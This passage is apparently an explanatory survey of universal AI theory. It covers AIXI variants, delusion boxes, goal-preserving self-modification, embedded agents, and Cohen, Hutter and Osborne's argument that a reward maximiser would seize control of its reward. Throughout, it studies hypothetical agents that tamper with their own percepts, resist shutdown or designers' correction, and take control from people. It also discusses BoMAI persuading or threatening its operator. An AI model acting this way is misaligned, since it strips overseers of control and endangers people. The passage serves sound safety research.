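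The argument assumes that the true environment doesn't already offer nearly maximal rewards forever, because if it did, the agent would have little to gain from a paradise. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only on average over time, such as BayesExp and Thompson sampling.

This theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI may stop exploring. In an example with a discount factor of 0.9, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 it gives 0 forever. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But after a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that it will always give 0 is at least 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable,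 given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

A proposed agent called Mentee explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human, choose its actions. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

### Death or ignorance?

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter question whether semimeasure loss represents death, writing that they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. AIXI's loss comes from programs that stop printing, and they may stop for reasons unrelated to danger. A program that models the destruction of the agent's machine might instead print black images forever. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short introduction to the paper, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation has not been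 "sufficiently justified".

They propose to treat the missing probability as ignorance. A semimeasure then represents a set of distributions, as the imprecise hypotheses in the previous section do. Such a set is called a credal set, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines as closed and convex. For the door, the set contains every distribution that gives "open" at least 0.6 and "closed" at least 0.3. The missing 0.1 may go to either outcome or be split between them.

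To compare policies, the agent still needs a single number for each one. The Choquet integral provides it. For a utility f that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db,

which adds up, over all levels b, the probability that the utility reaches at least b. Suppose an open door has utility 5 and a closed one 2. The agent is sure to get at least 2, so the levels from 0 to 2 contribute 2. The levels from 2 to 5 require an open door and contribute 3 · 0.6 = 1.8, for a total of 3.8. This is the expected utility if all the missing probability goes to the closed door, 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 2. For the semimeasures considered here, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set. Maximising it is therefore the worst-case rule from the previous section.

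If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation of a history gives a reward of 0 at every step. Death also gives 0 at every step, so every policy has the same value under both interpretations, and we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which one is right. In the perilous environment, however, the only rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation there gives a reward of 1 at every step, which adds 2/3 to the value of the risky policy.

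A third possibility is to normalise the environment, which amounts to ignoring the missing probability. Action 2 then always yields 2. The table also includes the older value function.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only endless histories count | 1 | 0 |
| Death, with rewards counted until then | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
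| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The environment is the same in every row, but the agent prefers the safe policy in the first two rows and the risky policy in the others.

Under the worst-case rule, adding c to all rewards no longer changes the agent's preference, because every endless history gains exactly c and the values become 1 + c and 4/3 + c. But the preference now depends on which rewards count as possible. If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, the risky policy's value drops back to 2/3, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify planning for the worst.

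### Utilities for histories that end

The choice between the death and ignorance interpretations matters even more when a utility function over whole histories replaces rewards. Alex Mennen had already proposed such an agent in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012). In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the death interpretation requires a utility for every finite history as well as every infinite one, and the designer can choose these utilities almost freely.

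Suppose a history that ends after n steps has utility 2^(−n) and an endless one has utility 0. The agent maximizes utility by dying as soon as possible. If the utilities are 1 − 2^(−n) and 1 instead, it does so by living as long as possible. Both functions satisfy the continuity condition that guarantees that an optimal policy exists. So under the death interpretation, no theorem can show that agents avoid death for every utility function. Wyeth doubts that it is easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful, and the paper doesn't offer one.

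The ignorance interpretation removes this freedom by giving a history that stops the utility of its worst possible continuation. An action certain to leave the agent without a percept is therefore never worth more than any alternative. This holds for every utility function, including the negative rewards that make AIμ seek death in Theorem 8. The interpretation also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, then a program can also approximate from below the best worst-case value in any of AIXI's candidate environments. Values under the death interpretation generally can't be approximated this way when rewards can be negative.

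But if the missing probability represents ignorance, the agent avoids gaps in its predictions, which may have nothing to do with death. It may avoid a harmless action because its models make no predictions about what follows. It may also accept the destruction of its machine if its models predict an endless series of black images and the utility function assigns that history a high value.

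## What if the agent is part of its environment?

In the dualistic model, the environment can stop sending percepts, but it can't change the policy, so the same function from histories to actions always determines the next action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is simulating them. But a robot that drives into a rock and damages its computer may choose different actions from then on. Someone could also read its code or rewrite it.

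An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on, so events there can change or destroy it. The dualistic model can imitate some of this. For example, an environment may treat every action after a crash as "do nothing", and AIXI's class includes environments like that. But the policy still remains intact outside the world, and AIXI does not account for the possibility that its own reasoning is one of the processes it predicts. No single theory covers all of embedded agency. Researchers have relaxed the dualistic assumption one part at a time, starting with the agent's inputs and its code.

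### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device for altering their own percepts. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program. The box runs the program on the environment's observation, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged. The box represents any shortcut a real machine might take by interfering with its sensors or reward hardware.

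Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use it. A reward maximiser adds up its rewards, each between 0 and 1, over a fixed number of future steps. A goal seeker gets utility 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. A prediction seeker gets utility 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. A knowledge seeker tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can by some future step.

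The reward maximiser can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Suppose it gives probability P to the box's existence, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but it doesn't use it. To be cautious, assume that if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and ignoring the idea earns the maximum of 1. Using the box is then worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box as soon as

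P > 1 / (2 − r),

and perhaps earlier, since the assumption was unfavourable to the box. With r = 0.5 the threshold is 2/3. An agent that already earns 0.9 per step needs a probability of about 0.91. For any r below 1, some degree of confidence is enough.

This calculation doesn't show that the agent ever becomes that confident. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to make P as high as necessary, but an agent with a dogmatic prior might never try.

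The goal seeker may need much less confidence. Suppose a fake sequence of three observations would satisfy its goal, while reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps. Using the box is worth at least P · 2⁻³ and going without it at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/128. The prediction seeker programs the box to show something monotonous once it considers the box more likely than not. Both agents stop seeing the world because they have to replace their observations, whereas the reward maximiser overwrites only the reward and still sees the world.

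The knowledge seeker is the exception. It learns nothing about the environment behind the box from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box.

These arguments depend on how utility is computed. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the states of that model. In one example, a variable in the environment keeps its value for four steps and is then set at random. The agent gets utility 1 whenever its latest action matches the variable's next value. If it watches the variable, it can predict three values out of four and guess the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it used a delusion box to feed itself fake observations, its model would still represent them as fake, and the agent would lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it doesn't use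 the box.

Hibbard's result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's, because their goal seeker's utility depends only on observations, whereas his agent's utility also depends on its actions. Without a record of its actions, an agent couldn't know that it had tampered with its own view. Hibbard offers two worked examples, not a theorem about a broad class of agents. He also acknowledges that once an agent has fully learned a deterministic environment, it can predict everything without observing, so it has no further reason to keep observing. The designer also has to describe the relevant variable well enough for the agent to find it in a model that doesn't exist yet.

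### When a reward maximiser acts like a survival agent

An agent that has a delusion box and cannot die risks nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau therefore put the agent's code inside the environment, where the environment can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there. In this model, death is the loss of the original code, not the end of percepts as in the semimeasure model.

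They then define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at every step at which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. In a special case, they argue, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like the best survival agent. The case has several conditions:

- The agent has a delusion box and knows its environment, so it has nothing to learn.
- The environment can replace the agent's code with only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
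- The agent can overwrite its reward and still receive all the information the environment sends, including the true reward.
- Both agents look equally far ahead.

The reward maximiser sets its reward to 1 as long as its code is intact, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton takes over. This reward is the same as the survival agent's utility function, so both agents make the same choices.

The reward maximiser protects its code mainly because the simpleton that would replace it gets a constant reward of 0. If the environment instead installed a program that left the box set to 1, the reward maximiser would lose nothing by being overwritten, though the survival agent would still lose everything. The range of rewards also matters, as it did for semimeasures. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the simpleton would get the best possible reward, and the reward maximiser would have no reason to protect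 its code.

Ring and Orseau present "statements" supported by "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard also notes that the arguments look formal but aren't complete proofs. The equivalence is easy to check under the listed conditions. Two further claims go beyond it. One is that reward maximisers in the real world would act like survival agents under "reasonable circumstances", and the other is that an agent which has to learn its environment would come to do the same.

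An agent that wants to survive also isn't necessarily good at surviving. Suppose the agent believes that action 0 deletes its code for one step, after which the environment restores the code. Once it is confident enough of this, it never takes action 0 again. It then won't find out if the action later becomes harmless, and it won't learn what the action would have revealed, even if it needs that information to survive.

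The behavior of the other agents is less clear. A mortal goal seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, or it might pursue its goal honestly. The prediction seeker has to watch for threats to its code, but watching a complicated world leads to prediction errors. The knowledge seeker also protects its code, since a simpleton can't choose informative actions, but it needs surprises as well as survival.

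Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the most suitable design for a general AI. Their argument supports only the narrower claim that such an agent wouldn't fool itself. It gives no reason to expect the agent's experiments to be safe for anyone else.

### Would an agent change its own goals?

An agent that can rewrite its code might also change its goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent would avoid this, because its current goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument and looked for cases where it fails.

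In their models, the first part of every action affects the world, and the second part determines what the agent will be at the next step. In the policy-modification model, the second part names the policy that will choose the next action. In the utility-modification model, it names the next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is best for that function. Some policies can't have names, because a set of actions can't contain every function that chooses among those actions. Ordinary learning, such as Q-learning, doesn't count as self-modification, because the policy stays the same.

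Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to a constant 1. Whether the agent submits this command depends on how it evaluates the future, and they define three ways to evaluate it.

To put numbers on them, suppose that the original utility function gives good play 0.6 per step and that the discount factor is 0.9. Without rescaling, the discounted total is 6 for 0.6 per step forever and 10 for 1 per step forever. Suppose also that after the change, the agent is content with everything and stops making legal moves, which the original function scores as 0.

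| Agent | Utility function it uses for the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of playing on | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a constant utility of 1 is always optimal for this agent. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues also prove that self-modification never changes this agent's estimate of value, so it has no reason to seek or avoid modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. An agent built on the dualistic model is typically ignorant in this sense.

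The realistic agent uses its present utility function and foresees what its successor will do. If it gave the command, the only useful move it could count on would be the one it made at the same time, worth 0.6, so it keeps playing. It has been proved that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, then at every later step, after any sequence of percepts, the policy in use takes an action that is optimal by the original utility function.

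The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose a successor would act worse than the original policy after some percept. The agent's beliefs give every percept a positive probability, so adopting this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, and an optimal agent doesn't adopt it. The same reasoning applies to the successor's choice of its own successor, and so on.

A realistic agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster, as long as it loses no value by its original standard. Its successor may also behave badly in situations it will never reach.

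Another of their results is that any self-modifying policy has the same realistic value as some ordinary policy that takes the same actions in the world without modifying itself. A policy already specifies a response to every history, so a single policy can do whatever a chain of successors could. Since the model doesn't limit computation, an agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goal. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies the two things an agent must do: anticipate how its successors will act and judge the outcome by its present utility function.

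Hibbard had proved a weaker result four years earlier. His agent never changes its policy, provided that the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. This last condition settles every tie in favour of staying the same, which would keep even an ignorant agent from modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way. They show that no optimal policy of a realistic agent does itself harm, whereas Hibbard shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. Their result is more useful for safety, because a designer wants to rule out such harm.

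### What goal preservation leaves out

The theorem is about whether an agent keeps its goal, which is different from whether it stays alive. Nothing in the model can kill the agent or modify it from outside, so the theorem covers neither its survival nor changes made by its designers. Everitt and colleagues still expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct a badly chosen utility function. That is a plausible extension, since a change made by a designer has the same effect on future actions as one the agent makes itself.

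The same loyalty could cause other problems. An agent whose designers want it to learn better values over time may rewrite itself to stop learning them. If they make it explore more than it considers worthwhile, it may remove the exploration. The theorem also gives no protection against the delusion box, because a realistic agent can leave its utility function untouched while tampering with the percepts that go into it.

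Everitt and colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent might become a survival agent that only wants to keep receiving its constant utility. They say it might instead be harmless and indifferent to being shut down, and they leave open which conditions lead to each outcome. If utility equals 1 after every possible history, the agent has no reason to prefer any action, including actions that keep it running. It would have a reason to defend itself only if some outcome were worse, such as someone restoring its old utility function.

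The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation and full knowledge of what each modification does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model but allows the agent to fall short of the best possible value by a small amount ε, as judged at the start. This shortfall can grow when the agent can modify itself.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the discount factor is again 0.9, so the most an agent can ever lose is 10. A loss that begins k steps from now counts for only 0.9ᵏ of its size today. The agent can therefore adopt a successor that will lose 0.01/0.9ᵏ at that point and still be within its allowance. The permitted loss grows by 11% per step, and after 66 steps it covers everything. In general, the expected loss at step t can be as large as

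min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)),

and Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come close to this bound. Agents that care less about the future can deteriorate faster. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same ε allows a total loss after only eight steps. An agent that stays within ε of the best value in every situation, and can't modify itself, never loses more than 0.01.

Faulty knowledge has milder effects than faulty optimisation. An agent that optimises perfectly but misjudges utility by up to 0.01 per step can lose at most 0.2 from any point onwards. If its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65. Neither limit grows with time, because such an agent never adopts a successor that looks worse to it, and its view of the world stays nearly right. The loss from using the wrong discount factor also has a fixed limit.

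These are worst cases, and most imperfect agents may do far better. The total loss never exceeds ε when measured from the start with the agent's own discounting, so the result matters only to people who care about the later steps more than the agent does. This is often true of designers, who may use a discount factor only to make planning manageable. For them, the theorem about perfect agents provides no long-run guarantee for nearly perfect ones.

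Tětek and colleagues still treat self-modification as a special kind of action by an agent that is otherwise separate from its environment. They note that self-modification may be impossible to define for a fully embedded agent, because no clear boundary separates the agent from everything else.

### Learning from one's own actions

One way to remove that boundary is to let a single process generate both the actions and the percepts. AIXI's candidate environments predict only the percepts and take the actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter study Joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's original mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward under those predictions. This is the most direct way to make AIXI part of what it predicts. Researchers had usually assumed that it fails, but had not proved it.

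Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true, and this can mislead it. Suppose the environment copies each action, 0 or 1, back as the next percept. Hypothesis C predicts every percept correctly but gives each action a probability of 0.5. Hypothesis D predicts the agent's actions perfectly but gives the correct percept a probability of only 0.6. Each step multiplies C's weight by 0.5 and D's by 0.6, so after ten steps from even odds, joint AIXI favours D by 6 to 1. AIXI ignores how well a hypothesis predicts actions, so it would favour C by 165 to 1.

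The full mixture contains far more than two hypotheses. For any computable sequence of actions, one of them predicts both the actions and the percepts correctly, so the mixture learns to predict the copying. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem on sequence prediction to show that this fails for some uncomputable sequence of actions. The probability the mixture gives to the next percept copying the action does not converge to one, and the joint probability it gives to the percepts falls to zero. AIXI's mixture can't fail in this way, because it includes the copying environment as a hypothesis.

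The failure is partly due to the use of semimeasures. If the joint mixture is rescaled so that its probabilities for the next symbol add up to 1, the rescaled mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. It is not known whether this also holds for environments with chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

In the theorem an adversary picks the sequence of actions, but joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce that sequence. Nobody knows whether it behaves well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst about its actions because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. None of those hypotheses therefore describes its behaviour, so realizability fails once the agent has to predict its own actions.

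### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Two AIXI agents that meet have the same problem, because each is too hard to compute to be on the other's list of candidates. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's list doesn't solve this, because the longer list changes the second agent's predictions and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding it there can then change the first agent's best policy, and so on.

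In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a solution called a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle tells a program whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if that other program consults the same oracle.

The oracle can avoid paradox on such questions by answering at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 half of the time, and neither answer counts as wrong.

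Reflective AIXI considers every environment that a program with access to such an oracle can generate. The oracle also makes the agent's own policy computable, so these environments include ones that contain other agents of the same kind, and realizability holds again. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. A program can therefore approximate reflective AIXI better the longer it runs, which no one has shown for AIXI itself.

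Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents. They think its main weakness is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself. Orseau and Ring went much further in 2012 with a model in which the agent is just a string of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

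### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with oracles. It replaces the environment with a "universe", a rule that gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent starts with a universal mixture over universes and updates it after every action and every percept. The mixture thus provides both a model of the world and a model of the agent. (Self-AIXI, a related agent, also predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about itself and its environment separate.)

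Unlike joint AIXI's class, this one includes universes that contain the agent itself, which makes realizability possible. One version uses reflective oracles, and another uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the mixture's own predictions. When a program never produces an answer, a reflective oracle may assign the program's probability arbitrarily to the answer 0 or 1. The new oracle leaves that probability out, as Solomonoff's mixture does. But all agents that use the new oracle must share one prior, and they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

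An agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence about what others choose. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that considers its opponent's choice independent of its own always does better by defecting. But if the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the copy making the same choice, cooperating is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates.

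The universal prior favors such reasoning because a universe with two similar agents can be described by a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under any universal prior, the agent's policy and its environment are never independent.

None of these theories of embedding includes a theorem that agents protect their own existence. The results on joint AIXI are about prediction, and those on reflective oracles are about what agents can compute and predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explicitly sets aside the possibility that the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, and lists safe self-modification as an open problem.

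The agent's planning rule shows why the question of survival doesn't arise by itself. To find its best response, the agent keeps the mixture's predictions of percepts but replaces the predictions of its own actions with a policy it is free to choose. Although it has a model of itself, it then assumes, like the ignorant agent, that this policy will choose every later action.

A more practical version plans only a few steps ahead and uses its self-model for the rest. Suppose it has learned that after a technician opens its casing, it tends to act in ways that earn little reward. It would then assign a low value to having its casing opened and might try to avoid it. This would be a form of self-protection, but it would depend on what the self-model had learned, since an agent that earned more reward after each visit would favor the visits.

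A general theorem would also have to restrict the agent's beliefs. Dogmatic priors, which can make AIXI follow almost any policy, are at least as powerful for embedded agents. Such an agent can believe that departing from a policy is itself strong evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for every deterministic policy, some beliefs make exactly that policy the agent's best response.

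## Would a reward maximiser take control of its reward, and can design prevent it?

The agents with a delusion box could overwrite their reward from the start. A real system would first have to find out that this is possible, and then stop people from undoing it. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would probably do both. In a summary for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying one "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". They argue for this conclusion informally from six assumptions and do not prove it as a theorem.

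### The box and the camera

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

Two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced. The reward could be the number on the box (the "distal" explanation) or the number the camera sees (the "proximal" one). As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both explanations predict every reward correctly, so more experience of the same kind can't show which is right.

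The explanations predict different rewards if someone holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The agent can arrange this, and if its reward then matches the number on the paper, it can discard the distal explanation.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.9 per step, cares equally about the next million steps, and would lose ten steps' reward, or 9, by testing. If the proximal explanation is true and the agent can then secure a reward of 1 per step, it gains about 100,000. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal explanation a probability of more than about 1 in 11,000. An agent that cared only about the next five steps could gain at most 0.5, so it wouldn't run the test.

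A sheet of paper is not enough to keep the reward at 1, because the people in charge would notice and switch the agent off. The interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just change a number in its own memory, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people could just as easily switch it off the next day. To keep collecting the maximum reward for a very long time, the agent has to control anything that could interrupt the signal, including people. It would also have a use for any spare energy, such as deflecting a comet, but people want some of that energy to grow food.

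### The six assumptions

Cohen restates the assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) and discusses where each might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does. | An agent that never considers where its reward comes from |
| 2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally. | A deliberately pessimistic agent, or one that stays close to imitating people |
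| 3. It probably has no large bias against the proximal explanation. | A program that has only ever played chess |
| 4. Testing the explanations costs little according to both. | An agent that looks only a few steps ahead, or no longer sees its rewards |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. | An agent that can't affect the outside world until its rewards are final |
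| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at any game it is possible to win. | An agent not much more capable than people |

The first four assumptions lead to the test, and the last two lead from the test to control. Cohen's deliberately optimistic estimates make the second, third and fourth the most likely to fail. For instance, he gives a 25% chance that the third fails for at least 35% of the very advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid the problem. He gives only a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption.

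For agents like AIXI, the third assumption matters most because it is a condition on the prior. Each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so in the example above, the test would stop being worthwhile if the proximal explanation were just 14 bits longer than the distal one. Looking a million times further ahead would raise this margin by only 20 bits.

Fourteen bits is very little if a program has to describe a camera from scratch. Cohen argues that an agent doing useful work in the real world already needs a model of computers and cameras, so its program needs few extra bits to identify the reward with what the camera records. A chess program would have to add the outside world to its model. Cohen's argument makes the third assumption plausible for general-purpose agents, but nobody has calculated the difference in program length for a realistic case.

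A dogmatic prior could also make AIXI avoid the test forever, so maximising reward implies eventual power-seeking only with a suitable prior. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) therefore go too far in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* when they write that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power and that this "follows straightforwardly" from maximising reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter write more cautiously that AIXI would "arguably" seek power whatever rewards its creators chose, and they give this as a reason to study agents with other utility functions.

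Cohen acknowledges that the fourth assumption combines two claims, that a test exists and that the agent gives up little by running it. Suppose an agent knows that it will see no more rewards, but still maximises the reward it would have received. It can't test which explanation of its reward is right, so it has to act on both. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and use vast resources to keep it there, while also working to raise the number on the box. Cohen thinks such designs might be safe, although the agent would lose some ability to refine its understanding of its goal.

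Cohen doubts that other AI systems could keep the agent in check, because guards that also maximise reward would have no reason to refuse an offer of maximal reward forever. But this argument applies only to guards that themselves satisfy the assumptions. A guard that maximised only its next few rewards would gain little from the offer.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

In the best-known objection, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and that the trained network need not value it. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might have learned to want pizza rather than reward.

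Turner later added a note that the post is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning in a model of the world. The objection therefore applies to treating AIXI as a good guide to systems trained in other ways, not to the argument about AIXI itself, because AIXI does plan for reward.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to work out what raises the score, and then use the rest to raise it. He argues that an agent that collects reward extremely well in general must be trying to collect it. One reader of his essay objected that an agent can form a hypothesis about reward without pursuing reward. The reader's example was a monk who predicts that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because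 they would change his goals. Cohen answered that an agent that pursues the score acts as a reward maximiser, whatever its deeper motive.

That answer is convincing as long as a high score goes with winning the game. But taking control of the reward matters only when the two differ, and an agent that used the score as evidence of how to win might then ignore the score. The answer is stronger for agents that never stop learning. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs. success metrics* points out that an agent with a training cut-off pursues goals only after training, whereas a continual learner learns and pursues them at the same time. AIXI and most agents in history-based theory keep receiving rewards for as long as they act.

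The monk's defender thought an agent might also seize the reward button to stop people from changing its goals. An agent could do this without wanting reward, but that conclusion needs a separate argument with its own assumptions. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones.

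### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove the incentive by design. Their agent, BoMAI, works in episodes of m steps and maximises only the reward of the current episode. It exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room, and the operator gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are final.

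Episodes in reinforcement learning usually restart the environment, but BoMAI's do not. Its world models use the entire history, and whatever the operator does outside may affect later episodes, but BoMAI attaches no value to rewards in those episodes.

It plans with the single most probable world model, whereas AIXI uses a mixture. It explores by letting a human mentor choose all the actions in an episode, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more.

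Two results concern BoMAI's ability, and both assume realizability for the environment and the mentor's policy. First, the squared probabilities of calling the mentor in each episode have a finite expected sum. A probability of 1/i in episode i would meet this condition, but a constant 1% would not. Second, with probability 1, any shortfall of BoMAI's expected reward per episode below the mentor's tends to zero.

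Whether BoMAI is safe depends on what it believes about its rewards. A computer stores them in memory, and an operator who had left the room might start a process that altered the memory. In one world model, the reward is the number the operator entered, while in another it is the number that ends up in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the history, just as both explanations fit in the example of the box and the camera. Under the second model, even an agent that cares about only a single episode could profit from power outside the room. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't by itself show that an agent will behave well.

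Their remedy is a prior that favours the first model. Each world model is a program with a limited number ℓ of memory cells during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight contains the factor

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

A model in which outside events influence the current rewards has to compute those events during the episode, which should take extra memory. A model without that influence can compute them after the episode ends. If the model with the influence needs 20 more cells and β is 0.1, the memory penalty favours the other model by 10²⁰ to 1.

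Cohen and colleagues call a world model "benign" if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof combines three facts:

- In the long run, the model BoMAI chooses predicts accurately.
- If β is small enough, that model probably uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
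- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than that.

The third is an assumption, and nearly all the safety comes from it. Cohen and colleagues report that among the better agents on a public leaderboard for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of test environments, memory use grows with the size of the environment. They offer this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested. The leaderboard doesn't include the relevant comparison, which is between two models of the same room that differ in what the reward is. The definition of "benign" also relies on causal relations between features of the real world, and Cohen and colleagues don't define these relations in full mathematical detail.

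The theorem puts no bound on how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious. A smaller β makes ambition less likely eventually, but it also reduces the initial weight of the true environment relative to wrong models that use less memory, so the agent may need more evidence to identify the true environment. Cohen and colleagues give only an informal argument about BoMAI's behaviour before the limit. They expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

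BoMAI is also "unambitious" only about the outside world. Inside the room, it has a reason to keep the operator from opening the door early, because an early exit would reduce its reward. It gains from solutions that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It might also threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that such a threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

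### Learning despite interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) assume the reward function is correct and ask whether people can interrupt an agent while it is learning without teaching it to avoid being interrupted.

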